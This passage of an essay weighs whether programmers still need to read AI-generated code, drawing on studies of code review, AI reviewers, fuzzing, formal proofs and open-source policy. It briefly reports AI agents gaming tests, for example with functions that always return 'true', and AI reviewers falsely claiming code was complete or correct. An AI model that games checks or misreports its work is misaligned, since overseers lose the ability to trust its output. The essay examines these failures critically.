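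It is unclear how much such files help agents, because the studies that Ghimire and Damian review had mixed results. One found that instruction files made agents faster, while others found little or no gain in success and higher costs. In one of these studies, agents followed explicit instructions well but did not benefit from general overviews of the project. In another, an architecture document helped an LLM keep to the intended design. antirez mainly wants to help the person directing the agent, but these studies did not test whether reading a design file helps that person make better decisions.

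Specification-driven development puts the document first. It has worked very well for dugmartin, the Hacker News commenter who spends hours on his specifications. Another commenter replied that they had found both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models left out big parts of a specification unless they had a way to check their own work, and that building one sometimes took longer than the job itself. A third recommended having the agent turn the specification into a checklist and work through it.

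The third commenter also updates the specification before asking for any new feature. If the code is bad, programmers can throw it away and generate it again from the same document. This gives them a strong reason to keep the document accurate, which they wouldn't have with a DESIGN.md that they write afterwards and rarely open. But a more detailed document can be harder for agents to follow. Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment in which adding structural requirements to a task reduced the share of tests that agents passed by 27 percentage points on average.

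### Code as the only exact description

Many programmers would object that only the code describes a program exactly. "The cache holds at most 10,000 pages" could mean that the limit applies at every moment, or only after someone adds a single page in the normal way. A programmer can find out which is true by reading the code. A DESIGN.md without any such ambiguity would be about as long and precise as the program, and someone would have to check it for mistakes too.

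This is a good reason not to treat an explanation as a substitute for the program, but a weaker reason for people to read all the code. Programmers don't understand 5,000 lines exactly after reading them, and they can often get an exact answer to a particular question by running the program, as with the cache, where one number was enough.

Code also shows exactly what a program does, but it may not show what the program should do. The three lines of `load_many` are clear, and a reader who didn't know about the limit would find nothing wrong with them. To find the fault, someone has to know the rule and compare it with the code. antirez wants people to know the rules and leaves most of the comparing to agents. In Yang, He and colleagues' study, agents most often went wrong in this comparison, when they claimed that the code did everything it was supposed to do.

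## Third argument: tests and AI reviewers find more faults than a human reader

antirez leaves most of the checking to agents because he thinks they do it better than he does. In the July essay, antirez expects Fable and GPT 5.6 to find many more errors and subtle race conditions in his sorted-set change than his own review will. The human in this comparison is a strong one, since he knows exactly what the change is meant to do.

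Even if the models find more faults than antirez, as he predicts, his own reading could still be useful, because the totals matter less than the kinds of fault each method misses. Suppose the models find 20 faults and antirez finds five, three of which the models also found. If he had not read the code, the other two might have reached users. To justify skipping the reading, he also has to assume that spending the same hours on QA would uncover something worse than those two.

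### What people find by reading

In 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird published *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a study of code review at Microsoft. Programmers and managers there most often said the reason for reviewing code was to find defects. But of the 570 review comments sorted by subject, only about one in seven concerned a defect, and most of those defects were small logic errors. About twice as many comments suggested improvements to code that already worked. Reviews also helped team members keep track of each other's work.

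Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius had found something similar in 2009, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* In the reviews they examined, by both professionals and students, about three quarters of the faults made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect what the program did.

antirez's reviews of Redis, which by his account mostly turn up matters of taste, seem to fit this pattern. If that is all a review produces, an expert's time is a high price for it.

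The remaining quarter still includes real errors. Both studies counted only what reviewers reported, and programmers had often tested their code before the review, so few functional faults may have been left to find. Kemerer and Paulk's programmers found more than half of their own faults when they read slowly enough. The Microsoft programmers said that the hardest part of a review was understanding the change, and that people who already knew the code gave more useful comments. This is awkward for antirez, because the programmers he excuses from reading, those who control the ideas, would probably find the most faults.

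### How many faults there are to find

Reviewers of AI-written code have many faults to look for. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 LLMs, and the code contained a security flaw in 45% of cases. Veracode chose tasks where a known type of security flaw was possible, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to AI-written code in general.

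In late 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compared 320 pull requests written with AI and 150 written without it. It reported 10.8 problems per pull request with AI and 6.5 without. But the AI reviewer counted the problems, so the figures include its false alarms and leave out whatever it missed. They also reflect 2025 models, and antirez changed his mind because of later ones.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

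Detection rates published in early 2026 are unimpressive. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an LLM reviewed 30 items with five planted errors each, either in the session that had produced the item or in a fresh one.

| Where the LLM reviewed | Planted errors it found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| Same session, once | 28% | 26% |
| Same session, twice | 23% | 21% |

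A fresh session found no more of the errors but raised fewer doubtful ones, while a second look in the same session made the results worse. The last column probably understates the reviewer's accuracy. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which also uses 150 planted errors, explains that this kind of scoring counts a correct report of an unplanted fault as a false alarm.

A study from November, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), gives a better idea of current models. It tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on correct patches and on wrong ones that looked plausible. Haiku, the smallest of these models, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting. In 16 of those reviews it had described the defect, but perhaps it treated the behaviour in question as unrequested. A programmer might have caught those 16 faults by reading the comments, but would have missed all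 28 by looking only at the verdicts.

The models in that study also rejected correct patches 27 times, but 24 of these rejections described a real defect. In 18 cases the project's official fix had the same defect. One rejection described something that could not happen, and the researchers could not check the other two. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a demonstration, such as an input with the output it produced. This makes a review much easier to trust, because the programmer can repeat the demonstration without understanding the reviewer's reasoning.

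People and AI reviewers have rarely examined the same material. One direct comparison, *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), covers the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among the AI reviewers, OpenCode raised only 3.9% of the problems that people had raised, and Claude raised 3.2%. Codex did worse, and about a third of its reviews were too short to address the instructions. In one project, a person pointed out that the file mentioned a folder that did not exist, while OpenCode praised the file for getting the folders right.

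This is not a fair test of antirez's prediction, because an agent cannot run an instruction file to see whether it works, and the percentages leave out problems that only the AI reviewers noticed. But if the overlap for code were nearly as small, a long list of faults from Fable would not show that antirez's own reading had become redundant.

AI reviewers can find faults that people have overlooked. Anthropic describes how Claude looked for a security flaw in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. Claude first tested the program with many generated inputs and then analysed the code, but found nothing significant. It then read the history of changes, found an earlier security fix, and searched for other places that used the same function but lacked the fix. It found one such place and built a file that made the program crash. A person could have done this, but few people have the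 patience to follow up every old fix.

LLMs are also useful for finding logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own unwritten rules but keeps running, like the cache that exceeds its limit. Ordinary automatic tools rarely detect them because nothing crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using LLMs to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. This is encouraging for programmers who, like antirez, just ask a good model for a review.

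The faults that AI reviewers typically miss are less reassuring. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* gives an example from a program that converts colours between formats, where a check compares two colour models before each conversion. If they match, the two formats should have the same number of channels, such as one each for red, green and blue, and the conversion is safe. An LLM reading the code follows this reasoning and calls the code secure. But a special value meaning "any colour model" passes the check without any comparison, so an attacker can use it to make the program handle data of the wrong size. As with the cache, the fault is in an exception to the normal case.

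Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, found bugs in critical parts of its software that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed even at a very high effort setting. It found them while trying to prove the software correct.

### False alarms

An AI reviewer that reports many faults is useful only if most of them are real. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that LLMs often reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make them more critical without making them more accurate. The open-source project curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026).

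Even the strongest results are often reported without a false-alarm rate. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often security contractors agreed with its Mythos model's severity ratings (89% of the cases they checked) but not how often the model's unfiltered reports were wrong. antirez likewise expects the models to find more errors but doesn't mention how many of their reports he will have to reject.

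However, sorting real faults from false ones has become quicker. In the industrial study *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), LLMs examined warnings from conventional tools that scan code for suspicious patterns. The best method judged 93 to 94% of the warnings correctly. The LLMs' explanations also cut the average time a person needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. But this method only filters what the older tools report, so it can't find faults they miss.

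The most effective way to filter out false alarms seems to be running the program. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, by the database company Materialize, reports that in a small trial Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 but raised fewer false alarms, because it checked more thoroughly that each bug could really occur. This kind of reviewer needs more computing time, but it spares the programmer from reading code just to find out whether a report is true.

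### When every reviewer misses the same thing

A programmer who distrusts one AI review can ask for more, but antirez argued in April that this helps only up to a point. He was answering people who compared the search for security bugs to Bitcoin's "proof of work", in which computers try random numbers until one fits, so anyone with enough computing power eventually succeeds. He replied that when a model searches for bugs, repeated runs soon run out of new paths to explore, and after that the limit is the model's intelligence.

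Suppose a program has 100 faults and one AI review finds 27 of them. If each fault has a 27% chance of being found in any review, ten independent reviews will find about 96. Now suppose the model has a 45% chance of finding each of 60 faults and no chance of finding the other 40. One review still finds 27 on average, and ten find nearly all of the 60, but more reviews would not find the other 40. Someone who sees only the first review cannot tell which case applies.

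antirez's evidence was the OpenBSD bug. Weak models reported some parts of it because those parts resembled familiar mistakes. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, since they could see that each part was harmless but not what the parts did together. He thought it took a model as strong as Mythos to understand the bug. If he is right, a clean review may mean that the code is sound, or that the model is strong enough to avoid false alarms but too weak to see the fault. He tested this himself on one bug, so the pattern is plausible rather than established.

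AI reviewers can also agree on something false. *Refute-or-Promote* describes more than 80 agents that examined a supposed weakness in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Although some were told to try to refute the claim, all of them concluded that the weakness was real. One practical test then showed that it did not exist.

The worst case is a reviewer that misunderstands the code in the same way as the agent that wrote it, so antirez's choice of two models from different companies is sensible. In May he wrote that he had used only OpenAI's models for systems programming since GPT 5.3. If he kept to this for the sorted sets, GPT 5.6 was reviewing code written by an OpenAI model, and Fable's review was the more independent one. But even an independent and convincing review helps only if it leaves the finished program with fewer errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*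 (2026) measures this by letting Claude and Codex correct each other's programs and counting both the errors they fix and the ones they introduce.

### How antirez tests a release

antirez doesn't rely on reviews alone. The QA method he described in June starts with a text file that tells an agent to act as a QA engineer for a new release. For DwarfStar, antirez begins the file with the addresses of his machines, the key for logging in to them and the places where the files are.

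The agent reads the commits antirez has added since the last release and works out which parts of the program they could affect. Then it runs a long list of tests, paying special attention to those parts. In one test, it runs a model split across two MacBooks, using every model file that both machines hold, and checks that the output text makes sense. In another, it checks that the new release is not slower than the old one. antirez does not write down the speed he expects, because it changes with every release, so the agent must itself find a figure for comparison.

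To test the new Redis array type, antirez had an agent build a large application that used it. The agent set up the application as a company would, with copies of the data on other machines and on disk, then simulated many users over several days and looked for anything odd. He also suggests asking the agent which new features would surprise users, lack documentation or seem careless.

Some of these faults are almost impossible to find by reading the code, such as a program running too slowly on a particular MacBook, or two machines failing to keep working together for days. This is the strongest part of antirez's argument, because the agent does work that people mostly skipped.

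Automatic tests can miss faults even when they run every line. A program with ten independent true-or-false conditions may need only two tests to run every line, one with all the conditions true and one with all of them false. But the conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and both tests would miss a fault that appears only when two particular conditions are true and a third is false.

The comparison of speeds can similarly show that a release has become slower, but not that the program has been too slow from the beginning. If the first release already had the attention fault that antirez found in other people's software, every later release could keep it and still pass the test.

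An agent can also repeat its own mistake in the tests. If it wrongly treats a range as excluding the last item, it may write code that returns nine players instead of ten, and then a test that expects nine. The programmer can prevent this by stating the expected result in advance, which requires knowing the design but not reading the code.

### Race conditions

antirez singles out race conditions, and they are hard for everyone. A reader has to imagine how two parts of a program might interrupt each other at any point, and a test has to hit the right moment by luck. Suppose a race occurs once in ten million operations. A test with 100,000 operations has about a 1% chance of triggering it, while a busy server that handles 100,000 operations a second will run into it every couple of minutes.

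According to Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, Richard Hipp's database SQLite had a race condition that dated from 2010, and its developers seem not to have known about it until 2026. The developers were careful and SQLite's tests are famously thorough, but both had missed it. The developers never managed to reproduce the fault in normal use, so to check their repair they had to add code that forced the timing that triggers it.

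So a strong LLM would quite plausibly beat antirez here, since it can work through many more possible orders of events than he has patience for. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports some evidence for this. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to restate one of the company's code libraries in a formal, mathematical language, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions. However, Cherny did not have a person search the same code, so this shows that the model can find such faults but not that people would have missed them.

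Reports of races are also hard to confirm. AI agents now review patches for the Linux kernel and post their comments on its mailing lists, but they often describe a bug without providing a program that triggers it. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) explains that triggering a race may require two threads to run in a precisely controlled order, and perhaps a certain processor or setting. Until someone provides a program that does this, a maintainer has to work out from the code whether the report is true, so AI review for races can give people more code to read.

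### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program by automatically generating huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs, running the program on them and checking for crashes. Because the inputs don't depend on anyone's idea of what might go wrong, fuzzing can reach cases that the programmer, the agent and the reviewer all overlooked.

Ordinary fuzzing misses faults that don't cause a crash. Property-based testing addresses this by also checking a rule, such as that the items in a sorted set are still in order after any series of additions and removals. The tool tries to find a series that breaks the rule. Anthropic had an agent write such tests for popular Python libraries, including NumPy and Pandas, and it found hundreds of potential bugs. People still had to review each one before reporting it.

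This kind of testing suits antirez's approach, because a programmer who controls the ideas can state the rules without reading the code. It would suit the sorted-set change particularly well, since a tool could send the same random commands to the old and new versions and compare the answers. With the right commands, it could have caught the fault that let the same member appear twice, but it would not have caught the oversized index, because that never changed an answer.

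### Machine-checked proof

A fuzzer tries many inputs, while a formal proof covers every possible input. In a formal proof, someone writes down exactly what must be true of a program, and a small, trusted piece of software checks every step of the argument. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

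The method starts from fuzzing, which tests software on generated inputs. Many open-source libraries already have a harness, a short program that passes each input to the library. In *Pre-QED* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem compile the library and harness into one program. Claude then writes a proof about this program, and the proof checker Rocq verifies it. The proof shows that no input up to 64 megabytes can cause a crash, whereas fuzzing can show this only for the inputs it tried. The work covered 239 harnesses and uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try.

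The proofs are far too long to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines. Another project, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), used agents to prove that a small operating-system kernel called xv6 does not crash, and found 11 bugs. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof for each line of code. Rocq has checked the proof, so people only need to read the statement at the top and decide whether it is what they wanted proved.

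This is probably the best support for antirez's thesis outside his own work. It shows that people can have very good reasons to trust code that none of them has read. They still have to say precisely what the software should do, which is the job antirez wants them to do.

Choosing the statement to prove is difficult, however. Anthropic's proofs for the libraries mostly show that a program will not crash or misuse memory, so a library could pass and still give wrong answers. *Pre-QED* adds that a harness uses the library in only one way. For the shop's cache from the previous argument, a harness that only called `put` would allow a valid proof that the cache never holds more than 10,000 pages. `load_many` would still break the limit, because the proof didn't cover it. *Pre-QED* therefore proposes harnesses that cover every permitted use of a library. It provides them for 29 libraries as an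 open challenge, since the proofs are much harder.

The library proofs also leave out problems with threads, according to OpenNET, so they don't cover many of the race conditions that worry antirez. The xv6 proof covers parts of a program that run at the same time, but it shows only that certain bad things never happen, not that every process eventually gets its turn or that one process cannot spy on another.

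A proof also depends on everything underneath the program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a compression library, that had a proof in the language Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the software that Lean programs need in order to run. *Keel* (2026) presents a proved program for checking proofs inside the Linux kernel, and uses about 64 million damaged inputs to test the assumptions behind the program's own proof. The program never crashed, while the same inputs exposed five bugs in an older, unproved checker.

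The longest record comes from HACL*, a library of encryption code proved to match its specification and in use since 2017. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that in nine years the library's developers twice found mistakes in the specification, which meant they had proved the wrong thing. More often, users found bugs in the supporting code, about 1,800 lines that no proof covered, compared with 135,000 lines generated from the proved source. A programmer with an afternoon to read code would do well to read the specification and those 1,800 lines.

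## The case for still reading the code: understanding and responsibility

Even if AI reviewers could find every fault in a program, its developers would still have to change it later and explain it to its users. Some programmers think developers can't do either well without having read the code, and that people who publish software owe it to everyone who depends on it to read the code. Until AI reviewers are that good, the harm a missed fault could do is another reason to read it, and in some software that harm would be severe.

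### Understanding what one owns

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Alex Ewerlöf (2026), an engineer who writes about reliability, argues that a person has to answer for what an AI's code does, because nobody can fine an AI or send it to prison. He adds that people cannot be responsible for something they don't understand, and that they cannot delegate that understanding to an AI. He was an early user of AI coding tools and builds products with LLMs, but he thinks that keeping software secure and reliable costs far more than writing it, and that someone has to understand it when the AI fails.

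antirez could accept almost all of this. He takes responsibility for the code he generates, and he wants programmers to understand their software. He disagrees about how closely they need to understand it, and about whether an agent's explanation is enough. Ewerlöf's premise is also too strong if taken literally, since Torvalds answers for a kernel that he has mostly not read. It works better as a practical point. When a program fails, someone who took responsibility for it without understanding it can apologise but can't help much.

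Ewerlöf accepts unread code in some cases. The summary of his essay lists three: prototypes that test whether an idea works, software for personal use, and cyberattacks, where somebody else bears the risk. The essay itself now adds throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check. DwarfStar is close to these cases because its faults usually do little harm, so Ewerlöf might accept antirez leaving its code unread. antirez still reads the code for Redis out of respect for its users. They disagree mainly about software that falls between DwarfStar and Redis. antirez thinks most projects no longer need this kind of reading, while Ewerlöf thinks most of the software that companies pay engineers to build can tolerate little risk.

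The essay had drawn 476 comments on Hacker News by 29 September, which Ewerlöf describes as mostly favourable. One reply was that reading code never guaranteed understanding, and that systematic trials can show more. Naur's compiler example supports the first claim, since group B had all the code and still misunderstood the design. The shop's cache supports the second, since someone who loads 50,000 pages and counts them learns more about the limit than someone who reads `load_many` without knowing the limit exists.

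However, trials only show what a program does in the cases somebody tried. To choose those cases, and to predict what a change will break, a programmer needs some understanding of why the program behaves as it does. Reading the code is one way to get this, but perhaps not the best. Ewerlöf describes code as a by-product of reaching clarity. If that is right, people who only read an agent's finished code miss much of the benefit of reaching that clarity themselves.

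Some programmers use the term cognitive debt for the gap between what a program does and what its developers understand of it. The gap grows whenever they accept a change without studying it, which makes the program harder to repair or extend later. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, published on spinellis.gr, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis explains why agents make it easy for this gap to grow. Programmers used to fail when they tried to change a program they didn't understand, so they had to learn how it worked. An agent's change can pass every automatic test without anyone learning anything, yet Spinellis thinks people who work with AI need to understand the system better than before.

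antirez would let programmers catch up when they need to, by reading DESIGN.md and questioning the agent. This could save a lot of effort, because nobody will ever need to revisit some parts of a program. But the need may arise during an outage, when there is little time to check whether the agent's explanation is right.

### What maintainers owe their users

Matteo Collina had published his own position six months before he questioned antirez. He maintains Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and chairs the committee that makes its technical decisions. In *The Human in the Loop* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), he wrote that he now gives most issues to an AI first and reviews every line before it ships. He was answering Mike Arnaldi, a programmer who had built a market analysis tool in two hours without writing or reading any code. Collina asked who would be responsible if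 a bug in such a tool caused someone to make a bad trade, and who could fix it if it broke at three in the morning.

Collina thinks he would stop being responsible for his software the moment he stopped reviewing it. Users would still hold him responsible, so he must mean that he would no longer be doing what responsibility requires. When he reviews a security fix, for example, he asks whether it really closes the hole and whether it is the right repair, even if all the tests pass. An agent could help with both questions, but Collina says he catches cases where the AI is confident and wrong. He admits to having shipped contributions he did not fully understand, as he thinks every maintainer has, and says the bugs in them were harder to fix.

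Collina's largest example is a virtual file system for Node.js, which he built with Claude Code over Christmas 2025. Adventures in Nodeland's *The DCO Debate* (2026) puts it at almost 19,000 lines in about 80 files. Collina chose the architecture and designed the interface, and he says he checked every line. Reading that much code at 200 to 400 lines an hour would take 48 to 95 hours. Another contributor then started a petition against AI-assisted code in Node.js, arguing that nobody can be sure where an LLM's code comes from or which licence covers it. Reading the code more carefully could not have answered that objection. The foundation behind Node.js consulted its lawyers and found no conflict between AI-assisted code and the certificate that contributors sign.

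Collina wants the community to agree on what counts as a human review. He would ask submitters whether they understand the code and can justify its design, whether they can answer reviewers without going back to the AI, and whether they could still maintain it in a year.

A programmer who controls the ideas in antirez's sense could explain the design and probably maintain the code with an agent's help. Answering questions about the code without the AI is harder, because antirez's method depends on asking it. Requiring programmers to do so is reasonable while a change is under discussion, since reviewers want to know whether anyone has thought about it. A permanent requirement would be too strict, because after a year many people have to reread even their own code to answer questions about it.

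Curl's developers take a similar position. In *A human in control* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that people approve everything the project merges and that AI reviewers are not yet good enough to replace them. He wants to know how most of curl works because this helps him find bugs, support users and keep the architecture sound. He thinks writing the first version is no great feat and the real task is maintaining it for decades. But he also reports that AI reviewers often find another fault or two worth fixing in a complicated change after people can find nothing more wrong with it.

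### Unread code in other people's projects

Kent Beck's *Party of one for code review* lists the usual reasons for reviewing code as sharing knowledge, catching bugs before they affect others, maintaining shared ownership and keeping standards consistent. All four are meant for several people working together at a pace that leaves time for review. Programmers who work alone with an agent have no team to share knowledge with, so catching bugs is the only strong reason left. The other reasons apply again as soon as they send their code to someone else's project.

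Sending unread code also moves work to the person who receives it, who may need hours to read what an agent wrote in minutes. Discourse's *AI can code but it doesn't care about quality* (2026) describes how reviewers come to resent this and start to ask why they should read something that nobody cared enough to write. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, gives the example of a newcomer who submitted a pile of machine-generated patches to the memory management documentation and didn't answer when reviewers asked some sharp questions.

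*Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) says that most open-source projects have banned or severely restricted AI-written contributions, but gives no count. Linux accepts them on conditions. By September, the kernel documentation required tests as well as human review when an AI assistant finds and fixes a bug. The assistant must try to write a program that demonstrates any non-trivial bug, test its fix and state what it could not test, and it must never send anything itself.

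They found it harder to agree on disclosure. In July, the kernel developer Jeff Layton (2026) proposed dropping the rule that contributors mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag, partly because not everyone followed it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, objected that he wanted to know when he was reviewing such a patch. The maintainers decided on 8 October to drop the tag, as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), which quotes LWN's account of the meeting, adds that the maintainers still want contributors to explain in the covering letter how they made a patch. Torvalds, who strongly supports the use of AI, said he expects people to "understand what they are doing", which is much the same as what Ewerlöf asks for.

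That month, Torvalds submitted an AI-assisted change of his own to address an old problem that slows Linux down when many processors read the same file. Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. Torvalds ran the speed tests himself and measured a 23-fold improvement in an artificial test, though he expected much less in real use. Reviewers then found a race condition and raised concerns about the change's effect on the recovery of unused memory. Torvalds handed the work to a developer who had worked on the problem before.

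Few people know the design of a kernel better than Torvalds, and he also had tests and an AI review, yet the race condition went unnoticed until reviewers who had not taken part in the original session caught it. It is unclear whether they found it by reading the patch or with the help of AI.

Linux is short of such people. In November, Lorenzo Stoakes, who had long reviewed changes to the kernel's memory management, wrote that the number of AI-generated patches left him unable to review code outside the areas he maintains. He is keeping those areas, although TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* makes this sound like a resignation. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* gives a shortage of people as another reason. Stoakes wrote *The Linux Memory Manager*, probably the 1,300-page book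 that Paul McKenney had in mind, so someone who understands this code unusually well will now review less of it.

AI may also relieve some of the pressure. Posch reports that the kernel developers now have a review bot called Sashiko and run several leading models on each patch to weed out invented faults. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports his suggestion in November that the worst of the flood might be over. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that he also credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel. In BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs safely, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. Maintainers much prefer a good fix to another report, although someone still has to check the fix.

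### What a missed fault can cost

One well-documented failure came in early 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder had announced that AI wrote all the code and that he only had a vision for the technical architecture. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Nobody had switched on the rules that limit what such a key can access, so anyone could read and change the whole database. Wiz reported that this exposed about 1.5 million agent access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it.

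antirez would probably call this vibe coding, and with good reason. Who may read the database is one of the main ideas of such a site, and a programmer who controlled the ideas would have asked about it. A single attempt to read another user's data would also have revealed the mistake. But the founder thought he had supplied the architecture. Other programmers may be just as confident that they control their ideas and just as wrong. Reading the part of the program that decides who may see what is a cheap way for them to find out.

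It is hard to tell how common such failures are. *The Z/L Continuum* (Volkov, 2026) cites a Faros finding that incidents per pull request rose by 242%. Faros also found more merges without review, but this doesn't show that the unread changes caused the incidents. Volkov and Ewerlöf both mention Anthropic's frequent service outages, which Volkov concedes may be due to the services' growth. The evidence may get worse in Linux. LPAR complains that without the tag, it will be hard to know whether an LLM wrote the code behind a serious defect.

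Some industries don't let programmers decide for themselves whether to check the code. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, requires developers of critical programs to verify that the source code agrees with its requirements and design. For the most critical programs, someone other than the code's author must do this. Developers may use tools for some of the work if they can show that the tools are reliable enough, which would be difficult for an LLM whose answers vary from one run to the next. A supplement to the standard also lets them use formal proof.

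Legal liability for ordinary software depends more on the damage it causes than on how its developers worked. Under European Union rules due to apply from 9 December 2026, companies will be liable for injuries and property damage caused by defective software, even if nobody can prove negligence. They may still leave their code unread, but that won't excuse them from liability. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that regulators are not prepared for companies that forbid human review.

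### Teams that have stopped reading

StrongDM, a company whose software controls who may use a business's servers and databases, prompted this warning. In July 2025, three of its people started a team that came to forbid humans from writing or reviewing its code. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, placed the team at the "Dark Factory" level of AI use, where nobody looks at the code.

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) reports that the agents soon began to cheat. A function that always returns "true" passes any test that expects "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios describing what users want to do from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the code base so that agents could not adapt the code or the tests to fit. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test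 failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. The team estimates what share of the runs would satisfy the user.

That is a strange measure for software that controls access. If 990 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, the flaws in the other ten may be trivial, or they may let a dismissed employee still log in. McCarthy gives no figures for faults or incidents. He also suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which many teams cannot afford.

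A team at OpenAI allows people to review code but doesn't require them to. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, had the company's Codex agent build an internal product of about a million lines in five months. With three engineers, that is 2,000 to 3,000 lines each per day, not far below antirez's figure of 5,000. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product.

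Codex copied the weak patterns it found in the existing code, and at first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later turned their preferences into automatically checked rules, such as which parts of the program may depend on which, and had agents look regularly for deviations. The engineers presumably had to look at a lot of code on those Fridays to learn which rules they needed. As the agents produced more, the team ran short of human time for QA, which is where antirez wants people to spend their time.

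Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that new engineers made the team faster within two weeks. This is good evidence that newcomers can be useful in a code base nobody has read in full, but weaker evidence that they understand it because, as Spinellis points out, people can now change a program successfully without understanding it. OpenAI sells Codex, and it tried this approach on an internal test version rather than something like a bank's payment system. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years, which is when cognitive debt would be most likely to cause trouble.

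### How much to read

Volkov compared Lopopolo with Mario Zechner, who created a coding agent called Pi and told developers to slow down. Zechner said that people who have not read their code cannot help when it breaks and their users are screaming. But he is happy to leave non-critical code unread, while Lopopolo still wants people to inspect the system that produces the code. Volkov concluded that the choice should depend on the task. A person should read every line that checks users' identities or permissions, moves money, or changes data irreversibly. Ewerlöf also considers how many people a failure would affect, whether it could spread, and how soon somebody would notice.

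Both sides could probably accept a rule along these lines:

| Kind of code | What a person should do |
|---|---|
| Prototypes, personal tools and throwaway scripts | Check the results |
| Most of a product that the programmer maintains, if faults are easy to notice and undo | Control the design, test the program, have a separate agent review it, and read the code when an answer seems doubtful |
| Code that controls access, moves money, or could endanger people or destroy data | Do all of this and read every line |
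| Changes to somebody else's project | Read them before sending them, and be able to defend them in discussion |

In the online shop, checking the results would be enough for a script that counts last month's orders. The cache would be treated like most of the product, because a server that runs out of memory is easy to notice and restart. Somebody should read every line of the code that pays refunds.

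antirez already follows this rule in Redis, but he would not agree with all of it, and he would probably make the list of code that needs reading much shorter than Ewerlöf would.

They would also have to decide how to recognise critical code. Zechner would read the code to find out, which defeats the purpose if it means reading everything. Volkov would ask an agent to point out the critical parts, which is much faster, but an agent could easily miss flaws as small as those in OpenBSD.

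As models improve, some people will probably decide to read less code. If agents explained code reliably enough, even Ewerlöf might accept their explanations as a way to understand it. Collina would be harder to persuade, because his name is on the software and he considers reading it part of the job, however good the AI is.

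## Whether beginners can skip reading and writing code

In the July essay, antirez admitted that nobody knows yet whether young programmers, who may be unable to form a mental model of a program, will need to understand code closely. He advised them to build something small, such as a hash table, and doubted that they should check an LLM's output. He told them not to waste time reviewing JavaScript for a customer's website.

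Antirez's argument suggests that beginners should write code, but perhaps not read the code that agents write. But the programmers who control ideas well today, including antirez and Torvalds, learned to do it by writing and reading a lot of code. If the skill depends on that experience, people who start with agents may never be able to follow the essay's advice, which is a problem for its main thesis.

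This objection combines three claims. The first is that today's experts acquired the skill by writing and reading code, which is almost certainly true. The second is that there is no other way to acquire it. The experts' history can't settle this, because they had no alternative until a few years ago, but researchers have begun to study it by comparing people who learn with AI and people who learn without it. The third is that the skill fades without practice, which applies to experts, including antirez.

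### Learning with AI

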